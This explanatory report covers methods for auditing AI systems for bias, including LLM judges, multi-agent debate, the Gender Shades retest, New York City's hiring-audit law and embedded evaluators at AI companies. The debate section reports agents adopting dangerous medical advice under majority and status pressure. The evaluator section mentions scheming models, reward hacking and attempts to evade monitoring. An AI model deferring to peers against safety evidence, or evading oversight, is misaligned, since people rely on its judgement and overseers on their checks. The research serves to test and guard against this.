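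Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgement. A model that gets a question wrong will often fail to see why the same answer is wrong when another model gives it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared models with equally capable judges and found that the measured self-preference fell by an average of 99 per cent on a set of maths problems. On a broader test of knowledge, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

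Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference with something close to a checklist. The model compared two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of giving each an overall score. The answer that won at least three of the five comparisons won overall. Among the models with a large bias in either direction, this cut the bias by an average of 31.5 per cent. The new format also replaced separate scores with direct comparisons, so the checklist may not account for the whole reduction. The questions were everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, so the result provides little evidence about whether a checklist would help a model notice a stereotype.

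### When agents debate

In a debate, several agents read each other's arguments before one of them or a separate arbiter decides. Discussion among people can bring out facts that only one of them knows, but people also defer to majorities, senior colleagues and anyone who sounds certain. Models can defer too, even though they have no job to lose by disagreeing with a superior.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, tested debate among AI agents on 100 questions where web sources mixed safe and dangerous advice, such as to delay medical care. A single model that read all the evidence never adopted the dangerous advice. The researchers then divided the evidence among three or five agents, who stated a position, challenged each other and revised their views. An arbiter read the debate and the evidence, then decided. They kept the question and evidence the same and changed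 who argued for the dangerous advice, and how. The table shows how often DeepSeek's chat model, acting as both agents and arbiter, adopted the dangerous advice.

| Debate | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal status and balanced evidence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent argues for the dangerous advice | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| That agent also has a senior job title | 14% | 86% | 0% |
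| Agents with the dangerous advice sound certain | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| A majority argues for the dangerous advice | 68% | 100% | 2% |

Adding agents and extending the discussion each made the outcome worse. When most agents supported the dangerous advice, the share of decisions that ignored a safety warning rose from 72 per cent after one round of discussion to 95 per cent after three. GPT-4o and one of two Qwen models adopted the dangerous advice every time under majority pressure.

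The safeguards had three parts. The arbiter judged the evidence before it saw the debate. Software then removed names, job titles and expressions of certainty from the transcript. Finally, the arbiter could abandon its first judgement only if the debate produced new evidence. Simply instructing the arbiter to resist peer pressure was much less useful. It reduced unsafe decisions, but under majority pressure the software couldn't read 81 per cent of the arbiter's responses.

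These results show how badly a debate can go, but they don't measure how often that happens, because the researchers assigned agents to argue for the dangerous advice. A real group of agents might rarely have a majority in favour of it. The models were also much less capable than the best of 2026. Still, this experiment comes closer than the others to testing harmful content, and it gives a company good reason to have reviewers record a judgement before they see anyone else's.

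Mao and colleagues use "social bias" to mean deference to majorities, status and confidence, not unfairness to a demographic group. Other research on debate has a similar focus. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that debate amplified biases in how models judge answers. Most of the increase came in the first round, with little sign of recovery later. Okawa's *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) studied investment recommendations and the marking of other models' answers. Okawa's mathematical model predicts that a group will settle on a shared bias once its members' tendency to conform passes a threshold.

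Agents can also stick to their own earlier answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, treat this and deference to peers as two forms of one problem, and propose hiding who wrote each message. An agent that can't tell its own argument from another agent's has to judge both on their content. Anonymity would not help with a prejudice that all the agents share, such as rating applicants with foreign names lower.

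### Referring hard cases to a person

A human rater who is unsure whether a post breaks the rules can ask a supervisor, and has good reason to, because a wrong guess may count against them. A company that uses AI agents has to decide in advance which cases go to a person. It might send every case that involves a child, and other cases only when two models disagree.

In Kohli's main test of nine models on 1,000 items, sending every item on which the models disagreed to a person would have caught about 90 per cent of the majority's errors, provided the person judged them correctly. But the person would have had to judge 681 items. The majority was wrong on 37 per cent of those, or about 251. The models were unanimous on the other 319 items, and 9.1 per cent of their unanimous answers were wrong, or about 29.

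The share would be smaller in most real work, because Kohli chose the items so that people disagreed strongly on a third of them, whereas most messages to a customer-service chatbot are harmless and easy to judge. The 29 shared errors are harder to catch, because disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. A company can look for these errors by also having people review a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

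AI companies already use review and referral in live products. OpenAI normally runs its Codex and ChatGPT Work agents with an automatic review step and a confirmation policy. Its GPT-6 Astra model did better with the default protections than without them on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. These tests measured unintended actions, such as an agent exceeding its task, rather than biased or hateful output. They also tested the protections together, so the result doesn't show how much the review step contributed.

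A person who is referred a case may simply follow the AI's recommendation, as people did in the CV-screening experiment. They might do better if they judged the case before seeing the agents' conclusions, as the arbiter did in Mao and colleagues' safeguards.

### Testing a procedure before using it

The most obvious advantage of agents is that they can review more output than any human team could. Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day and 100 of them break the content policy. People who check a random 1 per cent will see about one violation. An agent that reads every reply and misses a fifth of the violations will catch 80. But because violations are rare, most of the replies it flags may be false alarms, and someone has to decide what to do with them.

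A person who sees one shortlist can't tell whether a hiring tool is biased, but a program that reviews every shortlist can calculate selection rates across all of them. A tester can also submit the same application to an agent 50 times under different names. A human reviewer would soon notice the repetition, but an agent doesn't remember earlier submissions unless the system supplies a record of them.

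Logs make this kind of checking possible. They may deter staff who worry about a later investigation, but they won't make an agent more careful unless someone uses them to change its instructions, permissions or training. Logs are mainly useful for letting an auditor rerun a decision, so software outside the agent's control should save the full input, the model version, every action and the result. The agent's own explanation is no substitute, since the models in Karvonen and Marks' hiring tests changed decisions with an applicant's apparent race without mentioning race.

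A company can also test a review procedure before relying on it. For example, it could give two reviewer agents a mix of 500 replies that break its policy and several thousand acceptable ones. If each agent misses 100 of the violations and both miss the same 60, then each agent's miss rate, m, is 0.2 and the joint miss rate is 0.12. Rearranging the earlier formula gives r = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. The company could then try a different model, a new checklist or different evidence for the second agent, and keep whichever lowers the joint miss rate most.

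Mao and colleagues tested their safeguards by removing one part at a time. In those runs, dangerous advice was adopted in at most 5 per cent of cases in any condition under the full procedure. Without the arbiter's initial private judgement, the figure rose to 16 per cent. Removing the step that hid names and titles made almost no difference. Such an experiment would be hard to run on a human committee, because its members would remember the cases and might behave differently once they knew about the test.

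The same design would work for demographic bias, which these experiments did not measure. A researcher could take a hiring agent that favours one group in a paired test, add a reviewer that can change its decisions, and repeat the test. Comparing three reviewers (a copy of the same model, a different model and a program that reports selection rates) would show which kind reduces the gap.

Tests of a review step should count wrongful refusals as well as missed violations. If either of two reviewers can block a reply, and each wrongly blocks 2 per cent of acceptable replies, together they will block up to 4 per cent of them. The total gets closer to 4 per cent the less their mistakes overlap. Two reviewers who make different mistakes therefore catch more violations together, but they also refuse more legitimate requests.

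## Before-and-after studies of external audits

Unlike a company testing its own review procedure, external auditors usually can't change a product as soon as they find a fault. Researchers who want to know whether an audit changed model behaviour therefore have to measure the product again later, which they rarely do. The fullest example followed up an audit of software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female.

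### The Gender Shades audit

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. Each company sold its classifier to software developers to build into their own apps, which could then inherit its errors. The researchers used the classifiers as ordinary developers would, submitting photographs and recording the results, so they needed no access to the models' weights.

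Existing collections of face photographs were poorly suited to such a test because some contained as few as 22.5 per cent women or 5.4 per cent people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Women made up 45 per cent of it and people with darker skin 46 per cent. They calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's classifier was wrong about 6.2 per cent of all the faces but about 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women, so overall accuracy alone would have hidden much of the problem.

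They then followed a procedure that security researchers use for software vulnerabilities. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to the three companies, with the company names removed, which gave each company time to respond privately. The New York Times reported the findings on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three companies. They deliberately named several competitors at once, because if one fixes its product, the others look worse.

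In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Error rate for darker-skinned women in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points | 17.0% |
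| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 points | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 points | 22.5% |

The improvement is too large to be chance. Microsoft's errors fell from about 56 to four on the benchmark's roughly 270 photographs of darker-skinned women. Overall error also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not achieve this by making the product worse for anyone else.

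### Whether the audit caused the improvement

Several details suggest that the audit had an effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Microsoft described changes to its training data and testing, the kind of decisions an audit would have to influence. Errors also fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifiers made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men in 2017 and had little room to improve.

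The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is of limited use because nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017. Estimating the audit's effect would require subtracting the change at unaudited companies from the change at audited ones. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 points. Amazon's would have fallen by about as much without an audit if it had been 49 per cent in 2017, and would not have changed if it had been 31 per cent. The lower figure seems more likely, because 49 per cent would have been far higher than the rate for any of the three audited products, but it can't be confirmed from the available data.

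The companies also differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru chose their three targets partly for market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the findings and may have already begun responding to them, which would make the audit's effect look smaller than it was.

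The timing also casts doubt on how much public pressure mattered. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and two weeks after the newspaper story. Two weeks is probably too short to collect new data and retrain a model, so the private notice, or work that IBM had already begun, must have mattered more than the publicity. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190, so publicity could more easily have influenced them.

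The retest used the same task and photographs, so it can't show how far the improvement extended beyond them. The companies had not received the photographs, so they could not train on them. But the published paper described the benchmark in enough detail for a company to build something similar, and IBM did. On its own version, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0 per cent in the outside retest. IBM had counted only the answers in which its classifier was at least 99 per cent confident, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Before the test, an auditor needs to set the rule for which answers count, or the company can choose the rule that makes its results look best.

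The new versions also did not solve bias in face recognition generally. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them on verification (deciding whether two photographs show the same person). Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A company can fix gender classification without improving verification, and verification matters more when police are looking for a suspect.

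To get better data, IBM built a large, varied set of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to be included. A company that measured only the gap in error rates between groups would have counted the dataset as a success despite the lack of consent.

The products later changed in ways that had little to do with accuracy. In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that inferred gender from faces. Withdrawing a feature removes its bias completely, but a retest of error rates would not show this as an improvement.

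### A health-risk score that predicted the wrong thing

A company can also fix the wrong part of a system if the auditor accepts the company's definition of success. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospital in the study automatically considered patients for its programme if the software gave them a risk score in the top 3 per cent.

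The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost over the next year. It did this about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have passed it. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

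Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, use this case to argue that auditors should ask who chose a system's objective and what alternatives they considered. An audit that begins after that choice may certify an unequal policy as fair. They write that a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The higher figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer's team replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The effect was smaller when the team trained models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

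Before publication, the researchers took their findings to the software's maker, which the paper did not name but newspapers later identified as Optum. The maker repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the data and the training method but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

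This is good evidence that changing the target changes the output, because almost everything else about the model stayed the same. The change also applied one rule to every patient, so it avoids the objection to adjusting scores separately by race. However, the 84 per cent figure comes from a trial model run on the maker's records. Finding out how many hospitals received a new version, or whether more Black patients got extra care, would require a follow-up count at the hospitals.

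### Meta's housing ads

Meta changed its advertising system under a legal settlement that set a numerical target and a deadline. Advertisers who buy housing ads on Facebook choose an eligible audience, and Meta's algorithms select which of those people see the ad. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought ads and found that Facebook could show ads to groups with very different racial mixes even when the advertiser chose the same audience each time.

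The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled in June 2022. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen an ad with its eligible audience while the ad is running, and adjusts Meta's bids for further views to bring the two closer together. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so the system estimates it statistically from information such as surnames and postcodes.

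The settlement required the two audiences to differ by no more than 10 per cent on most housing ads with over 300 views. By the end of 2023, Meta had to meet this limit on 91.7 per cent of those ads for sex and 81.0 per cent for estimated race or ethnicity. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, was responsible for checking Meta's figures, and the court kept oversight until June 2026.

Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen and colleagues tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), using only tools available to any advertiser. They found that it reduced the differences between audiences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

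They also criticised the target. Suppose an ad with an equal number of eligible men and women reaches 600 men and 400 women. If Meta cuts the number of men to 400, the audience is balanced, but no additional women have seen the ad. The target also counts views, so showing the ad three times to the same woman counts as much as showing it once to three women. Imana and colleagues designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers, which suggests that the extra cost came from Meta's design and not from the aim itself.

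The settlement covered housing ads. Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads, but in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann found that Meta's algorithms showed ads for some for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users.

### What these audits had in common

For each company, the auditors measured a gap between particular groups on a particular task, so its engineers knew what to fix and could tell whether they had fixed it. The companies could also change the models themselves, unlike an employer that rents a hiring tool. And each problem had a known technical remedy: more varied photographs, a different prediction target or an adjustment to bids.

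The pressure on the companies varied much more. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii faced newspaper coverage and competition from each other, Meta faced court proceedings, and the maker of the health-risk score cooperated before anyone had named it publicly. Public naming was therefore not essential, nor was it always enough. When Raji and Buolamwini published their results in January 2019, Amazon disputed their methods.

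Some companies also changed their own procedures in the months after Gender Shades. IBM published principles on trust and transparency, and Microsoft set up a committee on AI ethics. The evidence that their classifiers improved comes from the retest, which found that Microsoft had almost closed its gap while IBM had only halved its own. Readers could not have learned this from the companies' announcements.

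These cases can't show how often audits work. Researchers are more likely to write about an audit that led to a change, and they may never test a company again if it ignores the audit. New York City's compulsory audits cover many more employers, but they have no pass mark.

### When the model changes after the audit

An audit describes the version tested. In 2017 a company might release a new face classifier once or twice a year, but a chatbot's developer can change its system prompt, filter or underlying model within a week. Bias can also change direction without an audit, as the racial gap in Gao and colleagues' hiring tests did after 2023.

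In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published criticism of ChatGPT's answers to vulnerable teenagers. In October, it reported in *The Illusion of AI Safety* that it had sent GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, the same 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It judged 52 of the older model's answers harmful and 63 of the newer one's. The audit had apparently not led to safer answers, but if the two sets of answers were independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 15 times in 100. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the developer version, which lacked some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and said it had since updated the model.

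An auditor can sometimes put a limit on how much an update has changed. Suppose an audit finds that a hiring tool selects 50 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women, a gap of two points. The vendor then updates the tool. The auditor runs the old and new versions on the same applications and finds that the decision differs for a share δ of the applicants in each group. Each group's selection rate can have moved by at most δ, so:

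new gap ≤ old gap + 2δ

If 1 per cent of decisions changed in each group, the gap is now at most four points, and the old audit is still informative. If 10 per cent changed, the gap could be as large as 22 points, and the auditor needs to recalculate it.

The share of decisions that changed has to be known for each group. If 1 per cent of 10,000 decisions changed and 1,000 of the applicants were from a minority, all 100 changes could have been to decisions about minority applicants, which would affect 10 per cent of them. The calculation also assumes that the applications resemble the ones the tool now receives. An employer that starts advertising in another city may see a different gap between groups even if the tool has not changed.

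When selection rates are near 50 per cent, an auditor measuring a gap between two groups from scratch needs about 770 applicants per group to estimate it to within five points at 95 per cent confidence. Estimating it to within two points takes about 4,800 per group. A program can easily test that many artificial CVs, but if the auditor needs the outcomes of real applications, a small employer may take years to accumulate enough.

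A vendor that has learned the test inputs could keep its model's behaviour steady on those inputs while changing it on others. An auditor can guard against this by keeping some inputs secret and replacing part of the set each time. The auditor also needs to know when the vendor has updated the model, and an outsider with black-box access may not know this. A contract could require the vendor to report every version change, keep the old version available for comparison and pay for a new audit when too many decisions differ.

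### Evaluators inside AI companies

Another response to changing models is to have outsiders evaluate them inside the company during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release, although a model can do harm inside the company earlier. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the point about procedures also applies to bias, because testing a finished chatbot can't show whether anyone read the test results before approving it.

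Anthropic and OpenAI both began such programmes in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced AI models, were beginning to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so outsiders should see that information and publish their conclusions.

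*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives external evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators see only what a narrow investigation needs, and they need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval. Six METR staff are at the third level, where they can also publish without approval and have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They don't see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, details of the models' architecture.

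OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors.

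| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and staff | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | No company veto | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what staff say | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses internally |
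| Redactions | Categories fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to comment on redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see evidence that the public can't. It will also publish which requests for access OpenAI declined.

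Critics have focused on the limits on assessors' contact with employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

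METR's work at Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter even without a veto. METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Readers know that the evidence exists and what kind it is, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. By contrast, anyone could have checked the Gender Shades results by sending similar photographs to the same products.

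The companies also fund their evaluators differently. For its pilot, Transluce accepts money from OpenAI only to cover computing and equipment. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, Accenture, directly, because no independent fund for this work exists yet. An evaluator that hopes for a larger contract has a reason to soften its criticism. Diakopoulos's concern about conflicts of interest therefore applies more to some of these arrangements than to others.

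So far, the clearest effect of METR's reviews has been on documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version as the two had discussed. In October, METR agreed with a later report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to the company's safeguards. It recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring system end to end. If Anthropic does so and the system then catches more attempts to evade it, that would be a measured change like those Raji and Buolamwini found.

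None of the published plans mentions demographic bias or hate speech. At OpenAI, Apollo Research is looking for models that covertly work against their developers, METR for misbehaviour in a large training run, and Transluce for weaknesses in the company's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. At Anthropic, METR assesses risks, incidents and safety practices, and the research group SecureBio reviews the assessment of chemical and biological weapons. Accenture's work is the most likely to address harmful content, because it covers attempts to provoke bad outputs and tests of the models' safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

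An external auditor can run a paired test on a released model without working inside the company. An embedded evaluator could also check whether the company ran such a test before each release, compare the results across unreleased versions, and ask the staff who approved the release what they did about any gap the test found. The companies would first have to expand the agreements to cover bias.

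## Records of compulsory audits and of systems in use

AI companies can choose whether to admit embedded evaluators, but some audits are required by law. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who screen job applicants with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year. That law and the European Union's Digital Services Act have produced audit records for dozens of organisations, including some that might never have invited an outside auditor. The records are fairly informative about who complied, but much less so about whether any of the systems improved.

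### What New York City requires

An employer must publish information about the latest audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

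The share of each group scoring above the median can be a poor guide to how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 14 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43, which the required calculation doesn't show.

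The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws. The duties fall only on employers, not on the vendors who could retrain the tool.

In practice, employers decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore rent the same tool and only one may need an audit, because the other says its recruiters give more weight to something else.

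### How many audits researchers could find

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant might. In autumn 2023 they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on job sites. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

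A missing report doesn't prove an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided its tool is exempt, or may have posted the report somewhere obscure. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

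Some employers may also pay for an audit and then keep it private. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost much more, so publishing a low impact ratio may be riskier than withholding it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in the city.

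Only nine of 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. If employers mainly publish good results, the published ratios aren't representative of the tools in use.

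Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found less favourable results. By November 2024 they had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of position. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published any. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios were for race or for combinations of race and sex.

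The two results are more compatible than they look. Wright and colleagues' reports contained about 30 ratios each. If nine in 386 ratios fall below 0.8, independently of one another, a report with 30 ratios has about an even chance of containing at least one that low. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence of bias, particularly if it concerns a small group. In 41 per cent of the sets of results that contained a low ratio, a tool selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

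### Missing, pooled and invented data

In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing details far outnumbered the others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, the tool selected s of them, and x further applicants could belong to any group. The group's true selection rate then lies between two extremes:

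s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of white applicants and 90 of the 200 applicants known to be Black, or 45 per cent. The reported impact ratio is 0.9. The auditor doesn't know the race of another 100 applicants. If they were all Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for Black applicants would be 90/300, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all instead, the rate would be 190/300, or 63 per cent, and Black applicants would have the highest selection rate.

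Under extreme assumptions about the applicants whose group is unknown, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent. The true figure may be much lower still, but nobody can calculate it from the published audits.

About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. The law lets an auditor pool these records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Another 16 per cent used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. Some auditors generated the test scores at random. If random scores are generated without regard to race and sex, they will be about equal across groups regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

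These problems also prevent a before-and-after comparison. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. For those 13, they couldn't tell whether a different ratio came from a change in the tool or from a change in the applicants or the data selected, because the reports lacked version numbers. Some employers had posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. The law has therefore produced many impact ratios but no good evidence on whether the audits made hiring tools fairer.

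### The auditors' view

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners during the law's first six months. Getting the data was one of the auditors' main difficulties. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them, citing trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the data.

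The auditor's discretion is another weakness. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily" pick rows of data that gave excellent results. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess applicants' race or gender, but interviewees said some still inferred them from names. One client had no gender data at all and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is female.

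The interviewees also disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some offered clients advice on reducing bias, while others thought that an auditor who gives advice ends up judging their own work. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor. An auditor who advises the client may do more to change the tool, but their report is weaker evidence that the tool changed.

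### Enforcement that waited for complaints

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The audit examined New York City's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

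DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review could identify an employer that had not published one.

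DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mostly on complaints because its resources were limited. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls were misrouted and applicants often can't tell that a tool has screened them. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out Local Law 144 audits, write that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits and to review the audits more carefully. It would not set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified.

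### Results from a hiring tool in use

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of selective publication by using results obtained directly from a vendor, pymetrics. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

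Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues argue that employers rarely considered the others, because each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications.

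The company had taken more precautions than most. It aimed to remove bias from every model. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's own researchers had also published pooled selection rates that passed the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled all the positions, but not when they tested each position separately.

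| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions tested separately | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

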